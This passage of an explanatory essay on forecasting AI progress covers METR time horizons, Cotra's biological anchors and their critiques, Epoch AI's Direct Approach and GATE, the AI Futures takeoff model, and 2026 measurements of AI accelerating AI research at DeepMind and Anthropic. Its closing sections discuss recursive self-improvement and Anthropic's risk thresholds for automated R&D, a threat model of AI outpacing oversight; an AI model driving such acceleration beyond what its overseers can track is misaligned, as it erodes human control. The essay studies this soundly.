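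The same two curves give an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so there was hardly any progress by that standard. These are long extrapolations from two groups of tasks, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches a similar result with more of the data. He puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes at Google. Horizons converted from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest.

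Part of the gap comes from how people estimate time. Naam reports that, according to METR, an expert in a particular field may be up to 10 times as fast as the generally skilled people METR times. A task that OpenAI rates at four hours could therefore be much larger than one METR rates at four hours. This could explain much of an 18-fold gap, though probably not all of a 33-fold one.

It doesn't explain why the 80% horizon barely moved. METR fits a curve in which success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. In a real office, some short assignments fail because the instructions were unclear or a tool broke, and a better model may not help much with those. If one task in six fails for such reasons, reaching 80% is very hard at any length. On METR's cleaner tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Forecasters interested in job automation should probably use data like OpenAI's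 to set the level, and be wary of assuming that reliability will improve as fast as the 50% horizon.

Success also depended heavily on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Success varied more across METR's new open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

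### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

When AI's success rate on a task is zero, a forecaster has no trend to extend. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, based a general objection to extrapolation on this point in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). He accepts that extending trends often works for tasks at which AI is already somewhat competent, but argues that it fails for tasks AI can't do at all, and that most of the future economic gains will come from those tasks.

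His evidence is three past descriptions of AI that were reasonable when written but missed the abilities it gained next. In an influential 2013 paper on which jobs computers could take over, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do well at tasks for which a programmer could write out the rules. A few years later, economists described AI as a technology for making predictions cheap, which fitted the systems of the time. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do included none of the abilities that seemed most important nine years later, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions about a text.

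Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu repeated the mistake in 2024. Acemoglu took an estimate that language models could affect 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and multiplied it by an estimate that automation would be worthwhile for 23% of those tasks, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. If costs fall by about 15% on each, productivity rises by roughly 0.8% over ten years. Erdil considers this a fair estimate for a better version of the language models of the day, but a poor one for AI in ten years' time, because he expects the share of tasks that AI can affect to rise above 20%.

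ARC-AGI-3 supports his argument. In March 2026 a straight line through scores of under 1% would have put success decades away, but it came eight months later. Most of his examples, however, are not failed trend lines. Frey and Osborne, Ng and the writers on prediction judged what kind of thing AI was, and Acemoglu's calculation includes no growth rate. They all treated AI's abilities as fixed at one date, which is much the same fault Brundage found with static benchmarks.

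METR's and Epoch AI's scales answer part of the objection. A month-long programming task has a place on METR's scale even if every current model fails it, so a forecaster can estimate when models will manage it. A combined score can do the same for a benchmark on which every model scores zero, although according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* the score probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. Both methods assume that the new task is difficult in the same way as the old ones. This is reasonable for a longer programming task but doubtful for designing a useful evaluation, which no model has had any success at and nobody can place on the scale.

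For such tasks Erdil would start from the human brain, which shows that a certain amount of compute and data is enough. He estimates that developers already have as much of both as a brain uses on most tasks, and lack only algorithms as good as the brain's. Evolution found those algorithms with at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP of search, and he puts the total compute that people have used so far at between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. If the amount needed to find them is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, and the total grows 1,000-fold by 2030, the chance of finding them by then is 3 in 15, or 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure is higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. Starting from 10²⁶ instead gives 16% before halving, so the result depends little on the estimate of past compute. The assumption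 that every order of magnitude is equally likely matters much more, and no past data can test it.

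## Biological anchors: multiplying the trends to get a date

Even when AI can't do a task at all, a forecaster can estimate how much compute it would take to train a system that can, and when somebody will be able to afford that much. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast of this kind in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She wanted to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

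Her model multiplies three trends:

effective compute = training budget × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose the product grows by a factor of G a year, and the system requires 10^k times as much as developers can afford today. Then

years to close the gap = k / log₁₀ G

A gap of six powers of ten closes in about ten years if the yearly growth factor G is 4, and in six years if G is 10. Each extra power of ten in the requirement adds 1.7 years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate, so an error in the requirement shifts the date less when growth is fast.

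G will fall once budgets stop growing. *Slowdown After 2028* gives an example for physical compute alone. Compute grows 3.55× a year from 2022 to 2028, or about 2,000-fold in total. It then grows only 1.4× a year, so the next 2,000-fold increase takes another 22 years. When G changes from year to year, the forecaster adds up log₁₀ G for each year until the total reaches k.

### Six guesses at the requirement

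Cotra used biology to estimate the training compute for a system that nobody had built. The blogger Scott Alexander explains her main method in *Biological Anchors* (2022). The method assumes that a system as capable as a person takes 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run. If each of its parameters (adjustable numbers) accounts for about 10 of those operations, the system has about 10¹⁵ parameters. Cotra then estimated how much training data a model of that size would need. Each piece of data takes more compute if the model has to act for a long time before it gets feedback. This time, which she called the horizon, is very short for predicting the next word and could be months for running a research project.

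She didn't know which horizon would be necessary, so she used three ranges, and added three other biological comparisons:

| Comparison | Median FLOP required with 2020 methods | Most that better algorithms could save |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what a brain computes while a person grows up | 10²⁸ | 100× |
| Brain-sized model, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 100× |
| Genome: a model with about as much information as human DNA | 3 × 10³³ | 1,000× |
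| Brain-sized model, horizon of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 1,000× |
| Brain-sized model, horizon of weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 10,000× |
| Evolution: what all animals' brains computed over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 100,000× |

The medians span 13 powers of ten. Cotra gave the six comparisons a combined weight of 90%, according to Epoch AI, and left 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

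With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the model gave a 46% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she summarized the original results as a median of about 2050 and a roughly 15% probability by 2036. She also moved her median to 2040, mainly because she now thought AI would only need to be able to do most of the work of AI research, since it could then speed up everything else.

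### Two sets of forecasts for the same inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. Some of its questions closely matched Cotra's inputs. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the answers into Cotra's model. About 31 superforecasters answered each of these questions. The last column below uses Epoch AI's current trends for hardware and budgets, and a round figure of 3× a year for algorithms:

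| Input | Cotra, from 2025 | Superforecasters, from 2024 | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar doubles every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Largest training budget doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 7 months |
| Compute for a fixed result halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 8 months |
| Combined growth per year | 2.1–2.5× | 2.0× | about 15× |

Cotra and the superforecasters both predicted far too little growth in the early years. The last column doesn't yet prove their long-run figures wrong, because those are averages over decades and spending will have to slow at some point.

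The superforecasters' largest mistake was underestimating spending on training. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, whereas Cotra expected $1 billion in 2025. Epoch AI tentatively estimated that the largest run of 2023 had already cost $61 million. Growing at 3.5× a year, that would reach about $750 million in 2025, close to Cotra's number. Many of the superforecasters had estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier, while Cotra had worked backwards from how much a company would be willing to pay for a transformative system.

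Some superforecasters started from old data and predicted future hardware prices above what buyers were already paying. Their question also asked for retail prices, while Cotra had allowed for the discounts large companies get. The superforecasters predicted algorithmic progress better than Cotra did, although their question was about image recognition.

With the superforecasters' median inputs, Cotra's model gives a date of about 2090, and the probability by 2050 falls from 46% to 20%. This date is about 40 years later than with Cotra's inputs, despite similar combined growth rates (2.0× and 2.1–2.5×), partly because the superforecasters started from a level about 150 times lower. The rest of the difference comes from the limit on savings from better algorithms, in the last column of Cotra's table. After that limit is reached, only budgets and chips contribute to growth, which slows to 1.7×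 a year with Cotra's inputs and 1.3× with the superforecasters'.

The experts' inputs were closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, by around a factor of ten, but they gave similar dates to the superforecasters' when Hadshar ran the model on them. The main exception was the experts' most aggressive set, which gave a 51% chance by 2050, compared with 32% for the superforecasters' most aggressive set.

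The superforecasters didn't believe the model's output. With their own inputs, it gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, they said 3.75%. For that question, transformative AI meant a year in which the world economy grew to at least 115% of its previous peak. They also gave a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, which is inconsistent because the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070.

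### Correcting the growth rate

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) compared Cotra's inputs with the record since 2020. He found that she was close on spending and FLOP per dollar, and furthest off on algorithmic efficiency, which she had expected to improve about 30% a year. It actually improved about 200% a year, or 3×.

Cotra warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that doesn't exist. Alexander thinks she adjusted the rate in the wrong direction, because matching AlexNet was an easy target by then and gains at the frontier of AI have been larger.

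To see how much this matters, take the 12 powers of ten that Alexander says the model had to cross, starting from GPT-3's roughly 10²³ FLOP in 2020. He puts the assumed growth in effective compute at 3.6× a year and the actual growth at 10.7×:

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to cross 12 powers of ten | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original growth rate | 3.6× | 21.6 | about 2042 |
| Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, unadjusted | 4.7× | 18.0 | 2038 |
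| Only algorithms corrected, to 3× | 8.3× | 13.1 | 2033 |
| All inputs corrected | 10.7× | 11.7 | about 2032 |

The first date is earlier than Cotra's because her growth rates slowed over time. Correcting the figure for algorithms alone moves the date by more than eight years, and correcting everything else adds just over one more year.

This calculation lets algorithms improve without limit, but Cotra capped the total saving at 1,000× for the comparison in the middle of her range. At 3× a year, algorithms would have reached that cap in a little over six years, by 2026. If the cap stays, physical compute has to cover the remaining nine powers of ten, which takes until 2040 at the original rate of about 2.8× a year. Raising the rate of algorithmic progress to 3× therefore brings the date forward by only about a year unless the cap is raised too. Alexander's explanation leaves out the cap,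 although the cap was arguably as serious a mistake as the rate.

Alexander also reports that correcting the growth inputs in Tom Davidson's later model (2023), which adds feedback from AI to research, gives a date of 2030. *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025), the source of that date, changed both the growth rates and the compute requirement. The new growth rates alone moved the date at which AI could automate the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP would alone have given 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028, and Crox settled on about 2030 after considering several scenarios.

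The lower requirement depends on Crox's judgement that AI could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks in late 2024. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% takes a million times more effective compute, so an estimate of the current share also determines how much compute full automation requires. Crox considered 1–10% a reasonable range and admitted that it was hard to support with data. The evidence that better growth rates alone would have produced a forecast of 2030 is therefore weaker than Alexander's account suggests.

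Cotra's model also used single numbers instead of ranges for algorithmic and hardware progress. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who argued that this made the model overconfident. It gave only about an 8% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2030. A range for algorithmic progress that included 3× a year, with no low cap on total progress, would have raised the probability of early dates without changing the best guess.

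### The requirement without a trend

Critics have concentrated on the compute requirement, which, unlike the growth rates, has no record that forecasters can check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, argued that comparisons with biology are of little use for estimating how much compute an artificial system needs. He also reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, making the calculation irrelevant.

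*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) develops the objection by arguing that rough estimates often work because errors partly cancel, but only when every factor is roughly right. If five factors are each wrong by about a factor of two, in random directions, their product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. Averaging several comparisons doesn't help if none of them has much to do with the answer. In the evolution comparison, for example, over 90% of the computation took place in tiny worms called nematodes. The essay argues that this should have made Cotra doubt the method that produced her other numbers too.

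David Schneider-Joseph raised a more specific problem, which Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated how much less efficient the AI of 2020 was than a brain by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. She arrived at a disadvantage of about 2.5 powers of ten. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, but her model uses the result as the requirement for 2020 and lowers it every year after that. If she had dated it to 2000, her halving times of two to three years would have made the requirement 100 to 1,000 times lower by 2020. At 3.6× a year, that would bring the date forward by about four to five years.

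In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, agrees with most of the weaknesses that critics have pointed out. He argues that the model was never meant to produce an exact date but is still useful for setting limits on it. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he adds that much of Yudkowsky's criticism is aimed at assumptions Cotra didn't make about how developers would build transformative AI. The argument about limits is a reasonable defence of the high comparisons. If repeating all of evolution's computation would be enough, then the date when that becomes affordable is a kind of latest date, assuming the search works. The argument is a weaker defence of the median date, which Cotra also published and which people mostly remembered.

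Alexander argues that the extreme comparisons cancel out, so keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimates. He adds that an error in the horizon matters little next to a gap of 12 powers of ten. He is partly right. Moving the requirement by three powers of ten shifts the date by 5.4 years with growth of 3.6× a year, and by 2.9 years with growth of 10.7×. But the full range of 13 powers of ten still shifts the date by more than 12 years at the faster rate. And the cancellation shows only that Cotra's average is close to her middle guess, which could itself be wrong.

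A review posted below Cotra's report defends the structure of her framework rather than its numbers. It compares the framework to a climate model rather than a line drawn through past temperatures, because anyone who disagrees with an input can replace it and see how the forecast changes. People who have done this got dates from about 2030 to 2090. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who praised the model, kept the growth calculation but replaced the biological requirement with his own. These examples suggest that the framework is useful for finding out why two people disagree, but can't be used to determine who is right.

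The compute requirement can be tested slowly, by checking whether AI has an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution as training runs pass each median. If algorithms became 3× as efficient every year after 2020, Grok 4's training run in 2025 was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, or ten times the median for the lifetime comparison. AI has not yet had such an effect, which counts against that comparison. If effective compute keeps growing 15× a year, it will pass the next median, 10³¹ FLOP, in early 2027, the medium-horizon median in about 2030 and the evolution median in about 2035. If budgets stop growing in 2030, it will pass the evolution median in about 2040. Epoch AI's 2022 projection, which left out better algorithms, had compute passing only one of the six medians by 2040 and the last between 2070 and 2080.

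Over the next decade, developers may find out whether any of these amounts is enough. But this is only a rough test, because Cotra put a wide distribution around each median and the savings from better algorithms may depend on scale.

The other disputed point is whether Yudkowsky's new methods have already arrived. Alexander thinks not, because progress has remained fairly smooth and measurable. His critic points to reasoning models. Earlier GPT generations each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times as much as GPT-4, so training compute alone would have understated the improvement. A comment on the essay replies that longer reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it can't substitute for increasing training compute by many powers of ten. Both sides agree on the facts but disagree about how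 large a change must be to count as a new method.

### A scaling law in place of the brain

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, keeps Cotra's multiplication but derives the training requirement from language models. It estimates how much training a model would need for people to have trouble telling its scientific writing from an expert's. Epoch AI reasoned that such a model could probably do the research as well, which would be transformative.

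The calculation uses the same form of scaling law as Ho and colleagues. A model's loss, L, can't fall below E, the loss of a perfect predictor of human text, so L − E measures how much the model's text still differs from it. For an ideal judge, L − E is also the average amount of evidence that each token gives about who wrote it. Starting from even odds, a judge who wants to be 90% sure needs evidence worth ln 9, or 2.2. If human judges need s times as many tokens as an ideal one, the number they have to read is

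k = 2.2s / (L − E)

Epoch AI's 80% range for the necessary k was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a middle value of about 21,000, or roughly four scientific papers. Its median for s was 53. With those values, L − E must fall to about 0.0055. If compute is divided most efficiently between model size and data, the scaling law then gives roughly 10³⁴ FLOP, close to Cotra's middle comparison.

Epoch AI treated this as an upper limit, because there may be easier ways to automate research than imitating people's writing almost perfectly. It moved the distribution towards 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time, by multiplying each value's distance from that point, in powers of ten, by 5/7. That turns 10³⁴ into about 10³¹·⁴. In 2023 a budget of $61 million at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar bought about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six powers of ten less than 10³¹·⁴. To close that gap by 2029, the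 model's median date, effective compute would have to grow about tenfold a year.

Epoch AI also prevented trends from continuing forever. When an uncapped projection reaches v and the limit is l, the model uses

l (1 − e^(−v/l))

which is almost equal to v while v is small and levels off at l. For spending, the limit was a share of the world economy, with a median of about 0.14%, or some $165 billion for one training run at 2023 output.

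The probabilities were 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch AI described them as what current trends would imply, not its overall view. They also depended on recent choices, such as Epoch AI's decision in October 2023 to follow all significant training runs instead of only the very largest, which raised its range for yearly spending growth from 34–91% to 146–246%.

Replacing the brain with a scaling law makes the compute requirement less arbitrary but no more certain. With Epoch AI's central values for the scaling law's exponents, the requirement rises roughly as k to the power of 6.5, so if judges have to read ten times as much text, training takes about three million times as much compute. The 80% range for k therefore produces a compute range of 13 powers of ten, as wide as the gap between Cotra's lowest and highest comparisons. The adjustment narrows this only to between nine and ten powers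 of ten. Epoch AI polled its own staff to get the ranges for both k and s, and called s perhaps the most subjective input.

The method also assumes that the law holds for nine powers of ten beyond the largest model of 2023, that a law measured on internet text applies to science, and that a model that writes like a scientist can do what a scientist does. Imitating finished papers may be harder than doing useful research, as Epoch AI assumes in its adjustment, or it may be easier, because papers leave out most of the failed experiments behind them.

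More recent models estimate the compute requirement from measured capabilities. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes one that uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it takes to train an "automated coder", which it defines as an AI so useful that the leading developer would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Forecasters can check part of this estimate each time a new AI model comes out by comparing its horizon with its effective compute. They still have to decide how long a horizon an automated coder needs.

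## Models in which research effort drives progress

Forecasters usually relate progress to time, whether they extend one trend or multiply several. But chips and algorithms improve because people work on them, using computers and money. In AI all three have been growing quickly, and trends measured during that growth reflect it. If hiring and spending slow down, progress should slow too, even if each researcher stays as productive. If AI systems take over some of the research, progress could speed up without more hiring.

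Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling about every two years because the industry kept expanding its research. A forecaster who looked only at density would not have seen that the trend depended on a growing number of researchers.

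### Research that gets harder

Economists describe this with an equation that goes back to work by Jones in 1995. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which sets out a model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses it for both hardware and software:

growth rate of A = θ A^(−φ) R^λ

A is the level reached so far, such as algorithmic efficiency, and R is the research input, in people or money. The constant θ sets the overall pace, and λ sets how much progress speeds up when the input grows. If φ is positive, each further gain takes more research than the last, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. If φ is negative, earlier discoveries make later ones easier.

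With a positive φ, progress stays steady only if growing effort exactly offsets growing difficulty. When A grows at rate g, the term A^(−φ) shrinks at rate φg. When R grows at rate n, the term R^λ grows at rate λn. These have to cancel, so

g = λn / φ

For chips, the number of researchers rose 18-fold over about four decades, or roughly 7% a year, while doubling every two years is a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. The ratio λ/φ is therefore about 5. If λ is 1, the doubling time would have lengthened from 2 to about 3.4 years within a decade if the number of researchers had stopped growing.

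A steady trend determines only the ratio of λ to φ. Suppose research input in a field grows 50% a year and AI suddenly doubles it. If λ is 1, progress becomes twice as fast. If λ is 0.4 and φ is smaller in the same proportion, the field's past progress would look the same, but the doubling makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. In both cases the gain fades, because faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner. With λ at 1, the speed-up falls from 2 to 1.5 after one year and 1.3 after two, even though AI is still doubling the input.

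The acceleration lasts only if AI's contribution keeps growing. In the extreme case, AI does all the research, and its research effort grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−φ), so progress keeps accelerating if λ is larger than φ and slows down if it is smaller. This version leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. A shortage of compute could limit progress however good the software gets.

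### From time horizons to automated research

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a model that does include experiments. The model comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, and starts from METR's time horizons.

METR's own projection assumes that the time horizon grows with calendar time. In the AI Futures model, it grows with effective compute instead, so progress slows if companies run short of chips, money or staff. Better AI also writes code faster, which lets researchers run experiments sooner. The experiments improve algorithms, better algorithms raise effective compute, and more effective compute lengthens the horizon. Once the horizon is long enough, AI in the model becomes an "automated coder", able to replace a leading developer's whole programming staff.

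After that, most of the gains must come from what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. By then, faster coding matters less and less because experiments have to wait for compute. With better taste, a company learns more from each experiment. The next milestone is an AI with the taste of the best human researcher, which could do all AI research without people.

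The group fitted some of the parameters to data, including the past trend in time horizons. It estimated how quickly taste improves from how fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures. It describes the remaining parameters as "intuitive guesses", including how long a horizon an automated coder needs and whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier. The group argues that they do get easier, because an AI that outperformed people on tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which doubling at a steady rate would never reach.

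A simplified calculation shows how much these choices matter. Suppose AI can complete one-hour tasks 80% of the time, and an automated coder has to manage tasks of one or three working years (about 2,000 or 6,000 hours) equally reliably. The wait is then:

| Growth of the horizon | To reach 1 year | To reach 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 5.5 months | 60 months | 69 months |
| Doubles every 4 months | 44 months | 50 months |
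| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less | 27 months | 29 months |

In the last row the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so the required length hardly affects the date. The full model is sensitive to the same assumption. With Kokotajlo's parameters, it put the automated coder in 2029, but in 2034 with steady doubling. Steady doubling at the faster recent rate, about every four months, gave 2030.

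### Five years later, then 18 months earlier

The group's previous model accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, another of the group's forecasters, the old model predicted a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone, for January 2027, and the new model predicted it for December 2031.

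Revised parameters explain about one of the five years, and only 0.6 of a year came from horizons growing more slowly than expected. Another two years came from giving AI a smaller effect on research before it can fully automate coding. In the old model, doubling research speed permanently doubled progress, although the research equation implies that the effect fades. The old model also had a bug in how it estimated AI's effect in the years before the milestone. Slower projected growth in compute and staff and the inclusion of compute for experiments each added about a year.

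New data then moved the dates earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had adopted METR's revised tasks, added three new models, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). METR's later figure of 3.6 months is slightly shorter than either. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the table above, the shorter doubling time makes the date 19 months earlier, and the lower requirement makes it another 6 months earlier.

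Forecasts of what happens after coding is automated are much less certain. If only research taste improves, each doubling of research speed in the model takes 20% longer than the last with median parameters. But in 38% of simulations the doublings get shorter, and in 17% each takes at most 0.7 times as long as the last, as in the *AI 2027* model. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 26 years at the median ratio and just over 3 years at 0.7. Growth in compute would shorten the 26 years.

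Both forecasters adjusted the model's output in December 2025. Lifland moved its median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes, and Kokotajlo added a year to his. Kokotajlo called it the best available model of AI research automation, but he trusted its forecast of when the automated coder will arrive more than its forecast of what follows.

### Investment that responds to returns

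The AI Futures model takes companies' future spending as given, but other factors influence that spending, such as the market growth in Bettencourt and colleagues' study of energy patents. Their fitted exponents for solar show strongly diminishing returns, with a doubling of both cumulative public research spending and cumulative production associated with only about 55% more patents.

GATE makes investment part of the model. It is an "integrated assessment model", a type best known from climate economics. In models such as William Nordhaus's DICE, economic output causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces output. In GATE, investment buys effective compute, effective compute automates tasks, and automation raises output, which pays for more investment. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital,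 to make consumption over time as valuable as possible.

This can produce breaks that no past trend would show. In an invented example, a $100 billion system has a 20% chance of automating work worth $250 billion. The expected return is $50 billion, so nobody should build it. If a smaller system does well and the chance rises to 60%, the expected return becomes $150 billion and spending jumps. GATE has an optional setting in which investors are unsure how much compute automation requires and learn from results. Without it, the planner knows this amount in advance, which probably makes investment rise earlier than it would in reality.

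GATE also limits how fast investment can turn into compute by making each chip cost more when the world tries to buy many at once. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, described a similar constraint in an interview reported in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, saying that Google's present compute depended on decisions he made in 2024 and that everyone now wished they had twice what they had planned for. Hardware research improves only new chips, while software research also gets more out of the chips already installed.

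The compute can go into training or into longer reasoning when the model is used. Cotra's calculation left out the longer reasoning. GATE multiplies training compute by ι^(1/m), where ι is the increase in compute per task and m is between about 1 and 2. If m is 2, using 100 times as much compute on a task has the same effect as training with 10 times as much. Epoch AI caps this substitution because extra reasoning can't make up for a model that is far too small.

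Epoch AI lists many things GATE omits, including data, productivity growth outside AI, and the possibility that algorithmic gains depend on scale. GATE also assumes a single planner, so it can't represent companies racing each other. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median parameters put artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost everything people can, in 2034. But GATE bases its compute requirement on the same kind of reasoning as Cotra's biological anchors, so modelling investment in detail doesn't make that requirement more certain.

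### Measuring AI's effect on AI research

Both models assume that AI speeds up research, and by late 2026 there was some evidence of how much. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, concluded in October that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. The Russian site iXBT gives the figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* ("Google claims self-improving AI. The company's own report sees no acceleration", 2026). DeepMind's internal index of 92 tests had risen 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase in the rate was not statistically significant. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes and remained central to choosing directions and designing experiments. Argon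 itself scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and compute.

Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief, told the Financial Times in late November that advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, had sped up the company's development and led to its recent gains. He gave no figure for the size of the effect, as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes.

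The two statements could both be true. DeepMind released further models between them, and AI may have contributed more to those. Research may also be getting harder, so AI could be doing a lot of work just to keep progress on its old trend, as the growing number of chip researchers did for chips. The October figures are more useful to a forecaster, though, because anyone can compare them with next year's.

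The most detailed measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and estimates that progress has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

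METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. The research equation supports this reasoning because it implies that the effect of a one-off improvement should fade.

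Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing the evidence could help other developers go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In the same reply, he wrote that AI was speeding up research but that it was hard to tell exactly how much (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

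When individuals work faster, overall progress speeds up by much less. Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If AI explains 80% of the extra speed, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. These figures imply that the rate of progress scales with staff productivity raised to an exponent of about 0.22, so doubling productivity would speed up progress by only 16%. Compute for experiments may be the bottleneck, or the employees may have overestimated their productivity, as people consistently did in an earlier METR study cited by the AI Futures Project. If they were really three times as productive, the exponent would be 0.49.

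OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If either loss would slow a team equally, and doubling both staff and compute would double its progress, then agents make a team about 1.2 times as fast. This estimate is rough and based on a hypothetical question, but it is far below 12.

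### Whether the acceleration compounds

Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further, arguing that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra now works at METR but was not involved in the investigation. Her conclusion fits the central estimate, but the interval also includes speed-ups well below twofold.

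Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For it to compound, AI's contribution to research has to grow faster than the research gets harder. METR saw no significant bottleneck, but a year of faster progress isn't enough evidence to be sure. Under the AI Futures model's median parameters, successive doublings take longer when only taste improves. Pichai, who accepts that AI already helps to build AI, said in October that the industry was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement.

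Even well-informed people had expected less acceleration than METR found. Zvi notes that the METR team had not anticipated a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A forecaster can include feedback in a model without knowing how strong it will be.

### Simple trends and structural models

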